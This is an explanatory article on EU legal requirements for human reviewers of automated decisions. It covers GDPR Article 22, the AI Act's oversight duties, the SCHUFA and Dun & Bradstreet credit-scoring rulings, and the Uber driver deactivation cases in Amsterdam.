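# Legal competence requirements for human overseers of automated decisions

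## What is a human overseer of an automated decision?

A human overseer is a person assigned by an organisation to monitor an automated system and intervene when needed. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, for example on a loan, a job application or a welfare benefit. An overseer who checks individual outputs, before or after they take effect, is called a reviewer. Under several laws, having a human overseer has legal consequences, and some also require the overseer to understand the system and have the competence, training and authority to overrule it. The main ones are two European Union regulations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Under all of these laws, an overseer can approve whatever the software produces without judging it, and it is an open question how far legal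 requirements can detect or prevent this.

### One loan file, two reviews

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank's software reads her payment history and gives her a credit score of 480, below the bank's usual minimum of 550. The score and her file then go to an employee, who must approve or refuse the loan.

The employee opens the file and sees that two unpaid phone bills have lowered the applicant's score, but a letter shows that the phone company later withdrew both bills as mistaken. The employee knows that the software counts every unpaid bill, mistaken or not, and so disregards these two. The employee then considers the applicant's income and other debts. An older car loan already takes a third of her salary and the new loan would take another third, so the employee refuses the new loan.

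Now suppose the employee looks at the number 480, remembers the number 550 and presses "refuse" without opening the file. The applicant receives the same letter, and the bank's log shows the same entry, with an employee's name beside a refusal.

The two employees' reviews would lead to different decisions only if the facts were different. If the applicant had paid off the car loan last month and the software had not yet registered the payment, the careful employee would have approved the new loan, while the careless one would still have refused it. The careless employee's review is a hollow review, in which a person formally approves the system's output without an independent judgement that could change it. Since the careful employee also agreed with the software, agreement alone does not prove that a review is hollow.

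*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes a decision that formally belongs to a person but originates in a computer, where nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes official. It also quotes a 1992 European Commission warning that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is much older than current AI, and researchers have documented it in aviation and medicine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention. Tiredness, a heavy workload, a complex task, poor training, a badly designed screen or a lack of personal accountability for the result can contribute to it. People can also make the opposite mistake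 and discount correct outputs, and the unnecessary correction then harms the bank or the applicant.

Automation bias is only one reason a human review can be ineffective. The employee may distrust the score but follow it anyway, because the bank allows two minutes per file or because managers question every departure from the software's advice. Teaching such an employee about automation bias would change little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control in such cases, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

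### Where the person stands

Organisations place people at different points around an automated decision. The bank has at least four options.

| The person's job | How it works in the bank | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with the software's help | An employee weighs the score together with the rest of the file | There is no decision |
| Approving each output | The software proposes a refusal and an employee must confirm it | There is no decision |
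| Monitoring a running system | The software decides; an employee watches and can stop or change a decision | The software's decision takes effect |
| Hearing an appeal | The software has refused; the applicant asks a person to look again | The refusal stands |

The bank in the example asked its employee to decide with the software's help. An employee who never opens the file is in practice only approving the software's outputs, even though the job description hasn't changed.

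*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement in automated decisions by what happens when the person does nothing. A person is "constitutive" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, like a judge who receives a software estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending but must still decide on parole or a sentence. A person is "corrective" if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them, like an operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers often call the two positions "in the loop" and "on the loop", but they use these terms so loosely that the same one may describe a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation and a worker who labels training data.

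Small changes in procedure can move a person from one position to the other. If the bank's screen reads "confirm refusal", an employee who goes home early leaves the application undecided. If it reads "this refusal goes out at five o'clock unless you object", the same employee lets the refusal through. An established scale of automation levels places these two designs one step apart, but Baum and Laux object that this step gives the person a different kind of role.

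Timing also matters, mostly for people in the corrective position. An employee who checks a day's refusals before the letters go out can still reverse an individual applicant's refusal. One who audits the log at the end of the week can only change how the system treats later applicants, for instance by having it retrained. A manager can also act in advance by barring the use of disputed bills in the software's decisions, and can revise that limit as results come in. Appeals fit this scheme less neatly because the reviewer, like an auditor, acts after the decision but handles a single case. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of a customer who can phone and ask a human to reconsider an automated decision that shaped her insurance contract.

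None of these positions guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, so the careless loan employee is as constitutive as the careful one. They therefore also ask whether the person forms a judgement independently of the system or through it. A radiologist who examines a scan and the patient's history alongside the software's markings could in principle have reached the same view unaided. A clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care may have absorbed its way of assessing risk, and may apply it even when deciding to overrule the system. Baum and Laux treat this independence as a matter of degree and leave open the empirical problem of how to measure it. If they are right, a diligent loan employee could open every file and still, after some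 years, assess each one much as the software does.

Researchers also disagree about whether someone in the loan employee's position is an overseer. Gaube and colleagues separate the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it. In their hospital example, radiologists and emergency doctors carry out the task, using software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and safety officers who monitor whether the software's performance changes over time. In the bank, the loan employee would be carrying out the task, and a manager who checks a sample of finished decisions would be the overseer. Gaube and colleagues do not apply this distinction strictly, because elsewhere they count a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for a single patient as "real-time oversight".

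Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they expect problems, because someone whose approval keeps the process running is poorly placed to view it critically. They propose either a second, independent overseer at a higher level, who looks at patterns across many decisions, or a screen that shows employees where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark. For legal purposes the loan employee is a reviewer in any case, because the consequences of the rules depend on what that employee does.

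### Who answers for the review

The duties fall on organisations, which the two laws name differently. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, in this example the bank. The AI Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank bought its scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built the software for its own use would be both.

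Under this division, no single party controls all the causes of hollow review. The software company designs the screen and writes the instructions. The bank chooses and trains the employees, sets how many files they review each day, and decides how managers react when an employee overrules a score.

### A threshold in one law, a duty in the other

The GDPR and the AI Act give the human different roles. Under the GDPR, human involvement determines whether the restriction in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* applies. The article restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. "Solely automated" means that no person is meaningfully involved. The restriction therefore doesn't cover the bank's loan decision if an employee really judges each file. Otherwise, the bank needs one of the exceptions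 that the law allows.

This idea goes back to France's data protection law of January 1978. The final text, in the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile. It barred public authorities and private parties from basing one on such a profile alone. The EU's 1995 data protection directive adopted the second, weaker rule as a right not to be subject to such decisions, and listed creditworthiness among its examples. The GDPR later replaced the directive. *The European Union general data protection regulation* says that the directive's version remained a "dead letter", and that in practice much decision-making by computer supplements human judgement and so appears to escape the rule.

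The AI Act makes human oversight itself a legal duty for high-risk systems, which are AI systems in categories such as hiring or credit scoring that must meet the Act's strictest conditions for permitted use. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and deployers must assign suitable people to do it. Adding an employee to the credit scoring process does not exempt a bank from any of these requirements, because human oversight is one of them.

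Baum and Laux connect this contrast to their distinction between a gate and a switch. They read the GDPR's wording as requiring a gate, a human somewhere in the decision chain, and someone who merely clicks "approve" could meet that requirement. They read the AI Act as requiring a working switch, a person with the preparation and the means to intervene. On this reading, a bank that lets its software decide while a well-prepared person monitors it might protect applicants better than a bank whose employees sign every decision without reading it.

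This reading comes from two authors who say they set out to build a general vocabulary, not to interpret the Act's own terms. The half about the GDPR is also open to challenge. Bygrave, writing about nearly identical wording in the 1995 directive, argued that "solely" must cover cases in which a person exercises no real influence on the outcome, even if that person's name is on the decision. If that is correct, a perfunctory click never satisfied the GDPR either, and the two laws' requirements for a reviewer are more alike than the image of gate and switch suggests.

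Failed human oversight has different consequences under the GDPR and the AI Act. If a bank employee refuses loan applicants without opening their files, the GDPR treats the refusals as decisions made by the software alone, and its restriction on solely automated decisions applies. Under the AI Act, compliance depends on whether the software company and the bank did what effective oversight required of them, regardless of how the refusals are classified.

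## When does a human's involvement count under the GDPR?

Under the GDPR, a human's involvement counts if it keeps a decision from being "based solely on automated processing", which is a condition for Article 22 to apply. The regulation does not define this phrase or say what a reviewer must know or do. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities proposed a test based on the reviewer. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court looked instead at how far lenders' decisions depended on the score.

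### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It expressly covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example their finances, health or performance at work. A decision can also fall under Article 22 without any profiling. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) give the example of a speeding fine based purely on speed camera evidence. The Working Party brought together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states until a new board replaced it in 2018.

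The guidelines count cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing citizenship as legal effects. Decisions about credit, jobs, health services or university admission can be similarly significant. Most targeted advertising falls below that threshold, though an advertiser who regularly shows high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty may cross it. The bank's loan refusal easily qualifies, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

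In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody invokes it, although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions. The Article 29 Working Party had already taken the same view.

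There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision with significant effects if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and also lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The Article 29 Working Party interpreted "necessary" strictly. It wrote that the controller must be able to show necessity, and that an automated decision is not necessary if other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal. It accepted that the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, as when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A bank branch that receives forty loan applications a day would find it harder to justify automation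 on that ground.

For sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, one of the exceptions must apply, and the controller also needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Where the human comes in

If a bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must give applicants at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision instead, the article requires only that the law contain suitable safeguards. The CJEU largely removed this difference by holding that such a law must provide at least the same three rights. It relied on recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

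The legal effect of human review depends on when it happens. If a reviewer judges the loan file before the bank refuses the loan, the refusal can fall outside Article 22. Review after the applicant complains is one of the safeguards that Article 22 requires, but the original refusal remains solely automated.

Timing also matters. Suppose a bank's software sends out loan refusals unless an employee objects by five o'clock. The Article 29 Working Party describes a loan decision as solely automated when the software's answer goes to the applicant "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". On that description, a refusal the employee never looked at is solely automated, even though the employee could have stopped it. A refusal the employee examined before it went out may fall outside Article 22. Each decision is classified by how it was handled, so the same process can produce both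 kinds in one day.

### The regulators' test for a real review

The Article 29 Working Party defines "solely" as meaning no human involvement in the decision process. Under this definition alone, a single click by a person would take a decision outside Article 22. But the Working Party adds that a controller cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. This agrees with Bygrave's reading of "solely" and counts against Baum and Laux's.

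For the involvement to count, the guidelines ask three things:

- the controller must ensure that the oversight is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture";
- someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should carry it out; and
- that person should consider all the relevant data.

The careless loan employee fails this test because the refusal was based only on the score, while the careful one passes even though the result matches the software's. In the guidelines' example, a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews what is in effect a recommendation and takes account of other factors, and the example does not require the human to disagree with the recommendation.

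The meaning of "competence" is less clear. In legal English the word can refer to a formal power, such as a court's competence to hear a case. Here it probably means ability, because the guidelines mention authority separately and their passage on human intervention after a decision calls for "authority and capability". They do not say how much ability is enough. They prescribe no qualification, training or examination, and they do not say whether a reviewer must know how the system tends to go wrong. It is therefore unclear whether a colleague of the careful loan employee would be competent if they had the same powers but did not know that the software counts mistaken bills. That colleague might read the whole file and still accept a score that rests on an error.

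The phrase "all the relevant data" is hard to apply to purchased credit scores. A bank that calculates its own scores can show employees what went into them, but a bank that buys scores may receive only a number. Its employees can then study an applicant's income and debts carefully without learning that two phone bills lowered the score. The guidelines do not specify whether the relevant data includes the inputs to a purchased score.

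The Article 29 Working Party asks slightly more of a reviewer who acts after a complaint. That reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. This would include the phone company's letter if the applicant sent it only after the refusal.

The GDPR also requires controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and countermeasures, for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The guidelines advise controllers to record in it how much human involvement there is and at what stage. A regulator can then compare the plan with the practice. The assessment describes how the bank intends its employees to review files, but they may review them differently when they are busy.

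Two parts of the test can also conflict. The example about "other factors" concerns how the reviewer reaches a decision, while the phrase "actual influence on the result" suggests that the outcome matters. Suppose a careful reviewer considers every file and agrees with the software a thousand times in a row. A sceptical regulator could say that the results would have been the same without her. The better answer is probably that influence includes being ready to decide differently if a file warrants it, but the guidelines do not specify this.

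### What legal force the guidelines have

The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, and their cover describes the Working Party as an independent advisory body. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines in 2018, so they are the common position of the authorities that enforce the GDPR. But an authority can penalise a bank only for breaching the regulation, not for departing from the guidelines, and the bank can then ask a court to interpret Article 22 differently.

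In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition, as the guidelines do, but did not cite them. In a later judgment, the court went further than the guidelines on a person's right to an explanation.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something in future, such as repay a loan. To calculate a score, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

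In the case behind the CJEU's judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which elements it had taken into account and how it had weighted them. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

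OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the CJEU whether creating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the agency passes the score to a third party that "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The CJEU adopted the phrase "draws strongly" from this question, as it does not appear in Article 22.

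SCHUFA argued that the CJEU should not answer the question, because the Wiesbaden court could only check whether the commissioner had handled the complaint properly, and because SCHUFA had given OQ enough information and erased the score. The CJEU rejected both arguments. It held that a court hearing a challenge to a decision like the commissioner's must be able to review that decision in full, and that the question was not hypothetical.

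The judges then went through the three conditions of Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. They dealt with "solely automated" in one paragraph, noting that SCHUFA's activity was profiling and that the Wiesbaden court had described the score as automated in its question. They considered the lender's behaviour only when assessing the effect on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found as fact that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly. Since it played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, creating it was itself a decision under Article 22.

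The CJEU also warned that a narrower reading would leave a lacuna in legal protection and create a risk that organisations would circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal could be a decision, the score would be mere preparation and would escape the article. SCHUFA would then have no duty to give the applicant the information that the GDPR grants about automated decisions, including meaningful information about the logic involved. The bank would have that duty, but it generally does not have the information.

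Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can lawfully produce credit scores only if one of the exceptions applies. The only possible basis the Wiesbaden court had found in national law was Paragraph 31 of Germany's federal data protection act. It seriously doubted that the paragraph was valid, because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left that court to decide whether the paragraph authorises SCHUFA's scoring and, if so, whether it provides the necessary safeguards and respects the GDPR's general principles. If the paragraph fails any of these tests, SCHUFA has no legal basis and automatically breaches the prohibition.

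Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must now comply with Article 22, as well as the lender. The right to human intervention therefore applies at the agency too. If an agency supplied the score of 480, the applicant could ask a person there to look at the two withdrawn phone bills. That person could correct the score but could not grant the loan.

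### When does a lender "draw strongly" on a score?

SCHUFA sets no standard for a reviewer's competence. The CJEU applied "solely" to the scoring, in which no human took part, and never examined how bank employees reached their refusals. It is therefore uncertain how the ruling applies to a lender whose employees are competent and usually agree with an accurate score.

Two banks can have identical refusal rates even if employees judge the applications at only one of them. For example, two banks might buy scores from the same agency and each refuse 970 of 1,000 applications with insufficient scores. At the first bank, employees confirm the refusals without reading the files, and the 30 approvals go to customers whom a standing rule exempts because they have large savings. Employees at the second bank judge every file, find good reasons for 970 refusals, and approve 30 loans because the scores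 rested on mistakes.

If "draws strongly" refers to outcomes, both banks draw strongly on the score. The main support for this reading is that the CJEU relied almost entirely on the frequency of refusals. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholarship, likewise observes that a factual finding about the banks' refusals makes the score a decision. An outcome test is also easy to apply, since a regulator can count refusals without finding out what employees were thinking.

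The outcome test has the odd consequence that a more accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because careful reviewers will agree with it more often. An agency could therefore escape Article 22 by selling less accurate scores. A defender of the test could answer that the article serves other purposes besides accuracy. The CJEU mentions the risk of discrimination and the applicant's need to know the logic behind the score, and both remain when the score is usually right.

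The phrase can also refer to reliance. To "draw on" something normally means to use it, and a "determining role" suggests that the score causes the result. One could test this by changing the score and keeping the rest of the file the same. The careless bank's employee would approve at 580 the application she refused at 480, while the careful bank's employee would refuse it at either score because of the applicant's car loan. On this reading, only the careless bank draws strongly on the score, and a reviewer's competence matters as evidence of independence from it.

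This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better and also fits the regulators' guidelines, but it is hard to prove that an employee exercised independent judgment. A lender will say that its employees think for themselves, and an employee who sees the score before opening the file may not know how much it influenced her. Baum and Laux's worry that reviewers absorb a system's way of assessing risk applies here too.

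SCHUFA could be read more narrowly, as covering only cases with three parties. The CJEU's answer refers to a credit information agency and a third party that receives its score, and the argument about the gap in protection depends on one company holding the information and another making the decision. A bank that calculates its own scores does both. Under this reading, its refusals would be assessed by the usual question of whether a human was meaningfully involved. But the court also interpreted the word "decision" broadly, and that part of its reasoning does not depend on the number of companies involved.

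The judgment does not settle which of these readings is right, mostly because the CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's premise that lenders drew strongly on the score. It therefore did not need to define how much reliance is enough, and it gave no percentage. One could treat a very high refusal rate as evidence of reliance, which a lender could rebut by showing how its employees decide. This would reconcile the wording with the facts of the case, but the CJEU laid down no such rule.

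One refused loan can therefore involve two decisions, the agency's score and the bank's refusal, and different tests apply to them.

| What the bank's employees do with insufficient scores | Is the bank's refusal solely automated? | Is the agency's score itself a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm refusals without opening the files | Yes | Yes |
| Judge every file and almost always refuse | No | Disputed |
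| Judge every file and often approve | No | Probably not |

A competent reviewer at the bank can thus take the bank's refusal outside Article 22, but the agency that sold the bank the score may still be covered. This is awkward for the agency, because its legal duties depend on how its customers behave. Whether a score counts as a decision or only as information could depend on which bank buys it.

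### The right to an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had made this assessment.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Article 29 Working Party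 had read the same right of access more narrowly, as a right to general information about the consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

In the loan example, such an explanation could show the applicant that the two phone bills lowered her score and that without them she would have passed 550. This would help her correct the mistake. It would not tell her whether anybody at the bank opened the file, because it covers only how the software calculated her score.

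The GDPR guarantees this information at least for solely automated decisions with significant effects, so a bank that says an employee refused an application can argue that the guarantee does not apply. The applicant would then have to show that the employee's review was a formality to obtain information that might have helped her show it. SCHUFA eases the problem when the lender draws strongly on an agency's score, because the applicant can then seek the information from the agency.

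### Selecting people for a tax check

Automated results other than credit scores also come before human decisions. In the Netherlands, the state's lawyer and the data protection authority disagreed about whether Article 22 covers the tax authority's use of software to select people for checks. The software picks out returns that seem risky but does not set anyone's tax bill. An official may then examine the selected returns.

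The argument against applying Article 22 is that selection only prepares a decision, because the official can still look at the return, find nothing wrong and leave the tax unchanged. SCHUFA weakens this argument, since the CJEU refused to treat a score as mere preparation when the later decision depended on it. But in SCHUFA an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal, whereas selection for a check may lead to a correction in only some cases. If officials examine the returns properly, it is hard to say that they draw strongly on the selection.

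Selecting someone for a check might itself count as a decision, whatever the official later concludes. It would then matter whether being checked significantly affects the person. A request for one missing receipt hardly does, but a long investigation that holds up a refund might, as might repeated checks on the same group of people. A competent official at the end of the process would not change the classification, because no human took part in choosing whom to check.

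Even if Article 22 applied, the Dutch parliament could pass a law authorising solely automated decisions for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, a purpose that Recital 71 mentions. The law would have to include safeguards, among them the right to human intervention.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced its own version of Article 22.

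The Commission's proposal kept the three exceptions but presented solely automated decisions as something the GDPR allows under certain conditions, whereas the present text gives people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, while conditions for a permitted activity leave more room for argument.

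The Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, dropped the change in a first compromise text, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted in March 2026. In April the Council's presidency reintroduced a weaker version. The explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says the new text preserves the prohibition, the limited exceptions and the right of the individual. The substantive change is in a recital about the contract exception.

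The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, contains the wording of that recital. Under this wording, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. The controller must choose the less intrusive option only when several equally effective automated solutions exist.

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a regulator could ask the bank with forty applications a day why an employee should not decide them, since human review may be an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the June draft, the availability of an employee would no longer defeat the bank's claim of necessity. The bank could let the software decide alone and would have less need to rely on a reviewer at that stage. Applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards, so more would depend on whether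 the person who hears the complaint makes a real assessment. The recital sets no standard for that person's competence and does not define "solely".

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has its own position, which it expects to reach in February. The 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree.

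## How have courts and regulators tested whether a review was real?

Courts and regulators have mostly judged human reviews by the organisation's evidence of what its reviewers did. The reviewers' knowledge and training seem to have mattered little. The fullest European example is a case brought by four London drivers against Uber after it closed their accounts for fraud. In 2021, an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's description of its human review. In 2023, a higher court examined the same process and found that, for three of the drivers, Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic.

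Few rulings have tested whether a review was real. *Case Law on Algorithmic Management at the Workplace* (Hießl, 2021, updated April 2025) covers 22 judgments and nine administrative decisions from across Europe about software that manages workers, including labour-law complaints as well as privacy ones.

### How Uber closed a driver's account

Uber's software checked drivers' data for signs of fraud, such as repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Uber accused the drivers of posing as their own passengers to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to identify the more expensive rides before accepting one (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

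A signal from the software went to a risk team in Kraków, Poland. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that its protocols required the team to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. Two team members made the final decision, and van Helden adds that they had to agree.

On paper, this process largely meets the data protection authorities' test, under which a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Uber's reviewers could decide against the software, had instructions to look beyond its signal and needed a colleague's agreement. But a second signature adds protection only if at least one of the two employees examines the file. If the bank in the loan example required two signatures for every refusal and both employees looked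 only at the score, they would always agree.

### The 2021 judgments

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber's decisions had involved "meaningful human intervention" and so were not solely automated. The court did not test Uber's account of the review, because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. Under Dutch civil procedure, an uncontested statement counts as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*).

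Gellert and colleagues nevertheless called the case clear-cut because a team made the decisions. Their reasoning puts too much weight on the number of people involved, since a team can sign every decision without judging any of them.

WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021* reports that the court ordered Uber to show two of the four drivers the personal data behind its decisions. Uber had not told these two which fraudulent behaviour had led to their deactivation, and the data would let them check whether Uber had used it correctly. The court refused all four an explanation of the software's logic, because that right applied only to solely automated decisions.

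About five weeks later, the same court reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's deactivations in a separate case brought by six drivers. Hills (2021), in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, reports that Uber did not contest the claim, so the court accepted by default that an algorithm had unlawfully fired the drivers. The court gave Uber one week to restore their accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). In both cases, the court adopted the account that the other side had left unanswered, so neither judgment is good evidence of what Uber's employees did.

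### What changed on appeal

The four drivers appealed against the March judgment and now disputed the human review itself. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in an interview with Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project* that they were arguing there had been no meaningful human involvement.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal agreed with three of them that Uber had breached Article 22, because Uber had not shown that the risk team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

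Uber's own documents counted against it. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that Uber's privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent as an automated decision, and that the messages to the drivers mentioned no specific conduct. The court also considered that the team worked from Kraków. None of this is strong evidence of whether someone properly reviewed the three drivers' files. A privacy statement covers all users, a careful reviewer may still send a vague message, and an employee in Kraków can read a London driver's file as closely as one in London.

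The gaps in Uber's evidence mattered more. BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the evidence included no examples or figures of cases where the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The same summary ends by reporting meaningful human intervention in every case, which contradicts its own account of the reasoning and the other published accounts of the ruling.

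Uber said specifically that it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court found it sufficiently plausible that there had been real human intervention and rejected the driver's claim. Uber's message to this driver had also described the behaviour at issue.

### Why the interview counted for so much

Both Uber and the driver knew whether anyone had interviewed the driver about the cancelled rides, so the court did not have to rely on Uber's word alone. The driver had no way to know whether an employee in Kraków had opened the file.

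Contact with the person is still an imperfect sign of judgement. In the loan example, the careful employee judges the file without speaking to the applicant. A court that looked mainly for contact might consider this review symbolic. The careless employee could pass the same test by phoning the applicant, reading two questions from a script and refusing the loan because of the score.

Written reasons would be better evidence of a real review in the bank's case. A reviewer who hadn't opened the file would find it hard to write that the two withdrawn phone bills should not count and that the applicant's car loan is the real obstacle. Uber apparently produced nothing this specific about the three drivers.

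BDK Advokati concludes from the ruling that people must have a real opportunity to express their view before a controller takes a decision based on automated processing. This is probably too broad, because the GDPR guarantees that opportunity for certain solely automated decisions and does not require a hearing before every decision an employee takes with a computer's help. The ruling fits the regulation better if the court treated contact with the driver as one possible form of evidence that the review was real.

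### Who had to prove what?

In a Dutch civil case, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would have required the drivers to prove that nobody in Kraków had really examined their files, although Uber had access to the protocols, the logs and the employees' recollections. The GDPR, however, requires a controller such as Uber to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. Zwenneblog (2023), a law blog hosted by Leiden University, raises the question of whether the Court of Appeal partly reversed the burden of proof.

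A more modest explanation is that a court can expect the party that holds the information to answer an allegation in some detail, and can accept the allegation if the answer is not detailed enough. This fits BDK Advokati's account, which says the court found Uber's explanation insufficient. On this view, the drivers kept the burden of proof, but Uber never gave an answer that would have required them to prove anything. Under either explanation, a company's general description of its procedure may not be enough once the affected person disputes the review.

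Drivers do not get the same help in showing that a decision affected them significantly. In 2021, in a separate case brought by other drivers, the District Court rejected claims about how Uber matched drivers with passengers, because the drivers had not adequately explained why the matching affected them significantly. This difference is reasonable, since drivers can describe lost income from personal experience but cannot describe a review that took place inside Uber.

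Even a favourable rule on proof helps only people who suspect that something went wrong. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, argues that individual workers often do not know that an opaque system has breached their rights, and struggle to gather evidence when they do suspect it. A trade union can survey many workers and hire technical experts. The App Drivers and Couriers Union supported the Uber drivers, working with the data rights organisation Worker Info Exchange and a specialist lawyer. A single loan applicant who receives a refusal letter with an employee's name on it has no such support and no particular reason to doubt the letter.

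The right to an explanation did not help the drivers either. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. The drivers therefore had to win the argument about Uber's employees before they could learn how the software had assessed them. Metikoš finds the court's textual arguments unconvincing and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated.

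After the three drivers won that argument, Uber could not withhold everything as a trade secret. It had to disclose the factors its system had taken into account and, at an aggregate level, their weight. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

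### Did the reviewers' competence matter?

Uber presented its reviewers as competent. In 2021 it described a specialised team that relied on "its own knowledge and experience", in van Helden's words. In a statement reported in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), the company said its teams were "specially trained" to spot behaviour that could affect passengers' safety, and that the court had confirmed human teams carried out the review.

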